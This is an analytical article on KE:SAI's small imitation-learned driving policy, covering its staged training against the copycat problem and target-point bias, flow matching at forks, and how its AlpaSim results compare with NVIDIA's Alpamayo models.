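If a driving model's actions don't have to follow the reasons it writes, a model that writes none may drive just as well. On 2 November 2026, the research organisation KE:SAI released such a model, a policy with 68 million parameters that learned only by imitating human drivers. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that the policy scored higher in the AlpaSim simulator than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which are about 150 times its size.

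Training took less than a day on eight NVIDIA H100 graphics processors and used about 1,800 hours of public recordings. About 1,650 hours came from NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset, 124 from the nuPlan dataset, and 7 from AlpaSim's training scenes. Alpamayo 1 trained on 80,000 hours, which KE:SAI thinks NVIDIA selected from more than a million.

KE:SAI tested the policy on six benchmarks with the same weights, whereas earlier fully open models either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each. On all six, the policy performed about as well as the best published policies trained only to imitate human driving, with no further training in simulation and no tuning for a particular benchmark. This comparison excludes policies like RAD that also learn from rewards.

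The policy receives the current front-camera image, another from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive three *target points*, which mark the intended route 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead. It doesn't use side or rear cameras. KE:SAI left out lidar because some of the benchmarks don't provide it.

### Two inputs that make driving look easy

KE:SAI attributes much of the difficulty of training such policies to two shortcuts. One is relying on the car's own speed, which leads to the copycat problem. A policy that has learned to maintain its current speed will brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

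The other is the target points. They usually lie in the correct lane, so steering towards them gives a low error even if the policy uses little information about the road. As a result, the policy also follows points that lie off the road. Even a correctly placed point can lead it out of its lane. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a straight line to a point 40 metres further along the road passes almost 4 metres inside the bend, which is more than the width of a lane.

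Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found this *target-point bias* in nearly all the leading policies for the CARLA simulator, and found that the policies' good results depended on it. If a car drifts to the right, the next target point is slightly to its left, and steering towards that point brings the car back. The shortcut therefore hid the compounding errors that imitation would otherwise have caused.

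Nguyen and colleagues later showed that the bias persisted despite existing fixes. They attributed it partly to giving the policy too little information about its route, often just one target point.

### Adding the tempting inputs last

KE:SAI divides training into three stages, each of which starts with the weights from the one before.

| Stage | Inputs | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Images | To map the road and locate objects |
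| Midtraining | Images and speed | To plan a path without a route |
| Posttraining | Images, speed and some target points | To follow a route |

Neither shortcut can help in pretraining, because the network isn't yet learning to drive. In midtraining, it has to use the scene alone to choose a branch at a fork. In posttraining, KE:SAI freezes the part that processes images, so the network cannot lose what it has learned about the road.

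The order in which the inputs are introduced during training matters, even though the finished policy can use all of them. Suppose that following target points reduces the average path error from 10 metres to 1, and that using the images as well reduces it to 0.8. If the points are available from the start, the network can make nearly all of this improvement without learning much about roads, and learning about them would reduce the error by only another 0.2 metres. If it has only images at first, it has to learn from them to improve at all. By the time the points are added, it can already drive, and they help mainly where the scene does not show which way to go.

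KE:SAI tested this by training a planner with target points from the start, using as much compute as the staged version. The staged version did better. Pomerleau had scrambled one of ALVINN's inputs early in training for the same reason.

KE:SAI's researchers already knew which inputs to distrust and built that causal knowledge into the staged training schedule, whereas de Haan and colleagues' method finds the causes. Staged training therefore works only for shortcuts that someone has noticed and can withhold. A misleading feature inside the images, such as the ditch that one ALVINN network followed, would be present from the first stage.

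The schedule also doesn't completely prevent the planner from learning to copy the speed, which it receives throughout midtraining. The image from one second earlier gives the planner more information about motion by showing whether the car ahead is getting closer. Earlier images made driving worse in the tests by Wen and colleagues, but KE:SAI found that an earlier image helped. This may be because its network had first learned to recognise what the images showed, but the two policies differ in many other ways.

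### Why hide 91% of the target points?

During posttraining, KE:SAI hides each target point with a probability of 0.91. If it hides them independently, the probability that all three are missing is

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75

The policy therefore still has to plan from the scene and its speed in three-quarters of the examples. About 22% of examples contain one point, 2% contain two, and fewer than 0.1% contain all three.

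The rate has to be this high because a single point may be enough for the shortcut, and hiding each point half the time would hide all three in only 12.5% of examples. But at this high rate, all three points appear together in only about one posttraining example in 1,400, so the policy has rarely been trained on the combination it gets from a benchmark that supplies all three.

Hiding inputs does not reliably prevent shortcuts by itself, and it barely helped in tests by Wen and colleagues. KE:SAI hides an input from a policy that can already drive without it.

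### Choosing a branch instead of the middle

Without target points, the recordings contradict one another at forks, because some drivers went left and others right. Suppose that half of them passed 3 metres to the left of a divider and half 3 metres to the right. A planner that predicts one sideways position q, and trains by minimising the squared error, has an average loss of

½(q + 3)² + ½(q − 3)² = q² + 9

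The loss is lowest at q = 0, which takes the car straight into the divider. Either real branch would have a loss of 18, twice as high.

KE:SAI's planner avoids this by using flow matching, like Alpamayo's action expert. Suppose the random starting values have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the current value is half a metre to the right of the divider. A tenth of the way through, this value has about a 59% probability of belonging to the right-hand branch, so the planner still moves it in a direction close to the average of the two branches. Halfway through, the probability is 99.8%, and the planner moves it firmly towards the right-hand branch. Other random starts would lead to the left-hand branch, and very few would end in the middle.

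Averaging can make a policy more cautious, an advantage that a flow-matching planner can lose. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies in CARLA slowed down partly by averaging several possible paths. If half the drivers in some situation stopped and half continued at 10 metres per second, averaging would give 5 metres per second, while a flow-matching planner would either stop or continue at 10. If one driver in 20 took a risk, a planner that reproduced the recordings perfectly would also take it about one time in 20.

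### What the win over Alpamayo supports

NVIDIA argues that construction zones, partly hidden pedestrians and objects entering the road require more than matching a common pattern of driving. The KE:SAI policy is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. This small imitation policy outscored Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, even though Alpamayo 1.5 had also received reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore did not need language reasoning to compete at the level those models had reached.

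The models differed in much more than whether they wrote reasons, so the result does not show that reasons are useless. Differences in the route information they received may have been especially important. Alpamayo 1.5 can take navigation instructions, and NVIDIA's settings for Alpamayo 2 Super in AlpaSim provide the route in words only. If KE:SAI supplied target points in AlpaSim, its policy had much more precise information about where to go. In NVIDIA's earlier experiments with a small model, the route helped more than the reasons. A fairer test would train KE:SAI's policy with and without reasons and give both versions the same route.

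AlpaSim's scenes also came from the policy's main source of training data. NVIDIA reconstructed them from the Physical AI AV recordings, which supplied more than 90% of that data. This may not have given the policy much of an advantage over Alpamayo, which trained on a far larger collection of NVIDIA's own recordings.

KE:SAI helps NVIDIA run the public AlpaSim challenge (KE:SAI, *Making Progress Measurable*, 2026), so it knows the simulator well. The policy was released shortly before the deadline for the challenge's nuPlan track, and some people objected to the timing. According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), the organisers moved the deadline to 16 November so that teams could build on the new policy.

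Outsiders can check KE:SAI's work more easily than NVIDIA's. KE:SAI has published its code, weights and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures, and the training data are public. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo 1's weights but not its full training data, so nobody outside the company can retrain the model on the same data with the reasons removed and compare the results.

A small model is also more practical, because the challenge limits each policy to 16 GiB of graphics memory and has a target of ten plans per second. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 10-billion-parameter model alone take up about 19 GiB, while those of KE:SAI's model take up about 0.13 GiB. Storing each weight in one byte would bring the larger model's weights under the limit.

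KE:SAI compared its policy with Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 but not with Alpamayo 2. The larger version of Alpamayo 2, Super, had been available since 4 August, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面 (*英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*, 2026). The omission may not matter much, because Super's lead over Alpamayo 1.5 in NVIDIA's own AlpaSim test was smaller than the uncertainty.

Alpamayo 2 Edge might be harder to beat. NVIDIA released it eight days after KE:SAI's policy and trained it in simulation on the consequences of its own driving. Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声* (2026) reports that Edge drove about 15.15 km in AlpaSim per at-fault accident or departure from the road. NVIDIA ran 875 scenes three times each, for a total of 2,625 drives. If each drive lasted 20 seconds at an average speed of 40 km/h, Edge had fewer than 40 such events. Super's score of 1.50 probably counts other kinds of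 event too, so the two numbers do not show that Edge is ten times safer.

### How much in AlpaSim is really new?

According to NVIDIA, AlpaSim came with about 900 scenes of 20 seconds each, which is five hours of driving, or about 200 km at 40 km/h. Xu and colleagues found that long-tail scenes made up 0.03% of Waymo's logs. At that rate, five hours of randomly chosen driving would contain five to six seconds of long-tail scenes. NVIDIA describes its test scenes as long-tail, so they should contain far more difficult moments than that. Even so, 900 scenes can include only a few examples of any one kind of event, and every event is one that a car with cameras has already driven through.

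The policy's training data support the same conclusion. Its 1,800 hours of driving would cover 72,000 km at 40 km/h. An event that happens once per million kilometres would have only about a 7% chance of appearing in that data. If long-tail scenes occurred at Waymo's rate of 0.03%, they would total about half an hour.

The policy therefore can't have learned many rare events one by one. Either ordinary driving skills carry over well to AlpaSim's difficult scenes, or few of those scenes require anything else. The policy's narrow view makes the second more plausible, because a car that sees only ahead could hardly do well if many scenes depended on traffic approaching from the side or behind. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would have to score the policy only on scenes with events missing from its training data.

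The challenge is a broader test, with thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Scenes from unfamiliar countries test whether a policy can cope with new roads and signs, but they can still be uneventful. In October, the organisers corrected a scoring error that had wrongly failed cars for leaving the permitted corridor around their route, and rescored the existing entries.

### Would more demonstrations be enough?

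KE:SAI's policy did well with relatively little data, but it is unclear whether the same recipe with far more data would solve the remaining problems. Waymo's scaling study gives some support for adding data, but the 2025 study of training hours found sharply diminishing returns. Both studies also report mainly average performance, which can improve without any progress on rare events.

*Open X-AV* provides more direct evidence about difficult scenes. Its researchers combined several driving datasets and trained a simple end-to-end policy first on perception, then on challenging scenarios. The policy came second in Waymo's 2025 challenge, which used the long-tail scenes of WOD-E2E, behind Poutine, a reasoning model that wrote explanations. A simple policy trained on varied data can therefore come close to a reasoning model even in scenes chosen for their rarity, at least in an open-loop test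 like this one. The researchers credit the variety of the data, which may matter more than the number of hours. Codevilla and colleagues' policy did worse in a new town when it was trained on more hours without more variety.

Choosing which hours to keep could also help. At 40 km/h, a million hours of driving would include about 40 examples of an event that happens once per million kilometres, while a random 80,000 of those hours would include about three. If NVIDIA did choose its 80,000 hours from a million, it could have kept all 40 examples, but only if it had a way to find them.

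Other work that reports good results from scaling supplements the recordings. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) argues that learning from human driving scales well with data and computing power, but it trains its policy in a simulator that responds to the policy's actions. One version of the simulator reprojects recorded images, much as ALVINN's software did, and the other uses a learned world model. *RAP* (2025) notes that ordinary recordings contain few examples of recovery, and it creates extra training views with simple 3D graphics that take little computing power. Both methods help a policy recover from mistakes, but neither paper shows that the policy can handle an event missing from the original data.

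Simulation offers the clearest test of whether more demonstrations are enough, because it can supply an almost unlimited number. Nguyen and colleagues point out that imitation policies still struggle to drive reliably in simulation. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues at KE:SAI similarly describe rule-based and imitation-trained planners as good at regular driving but weak in new scenarios. They see more promise in self-play, and have built an open version of Gigaflow that can train on one graphics processor instead of eight.

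*DriveZero* suggests that imitation can still be useful, and that the main limit may be the human recordings. It first trains a teacher by reinforcement learning in interactive versions of recorded scenes. On the nuPlan benchmark, with some extra search while driving, the teacher scored higher than a replay of the human drivers' paths. A camera-only policy then learned to copy the teacher. It achieved the best results on two versions of NAVSIM and on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark, without copying any human paths. The teacher can also demonstrate several responses to the same scene, each with a different goal, whereas a recording contains only one. The training scenes still come from real drives, which limits how unusual they can be.
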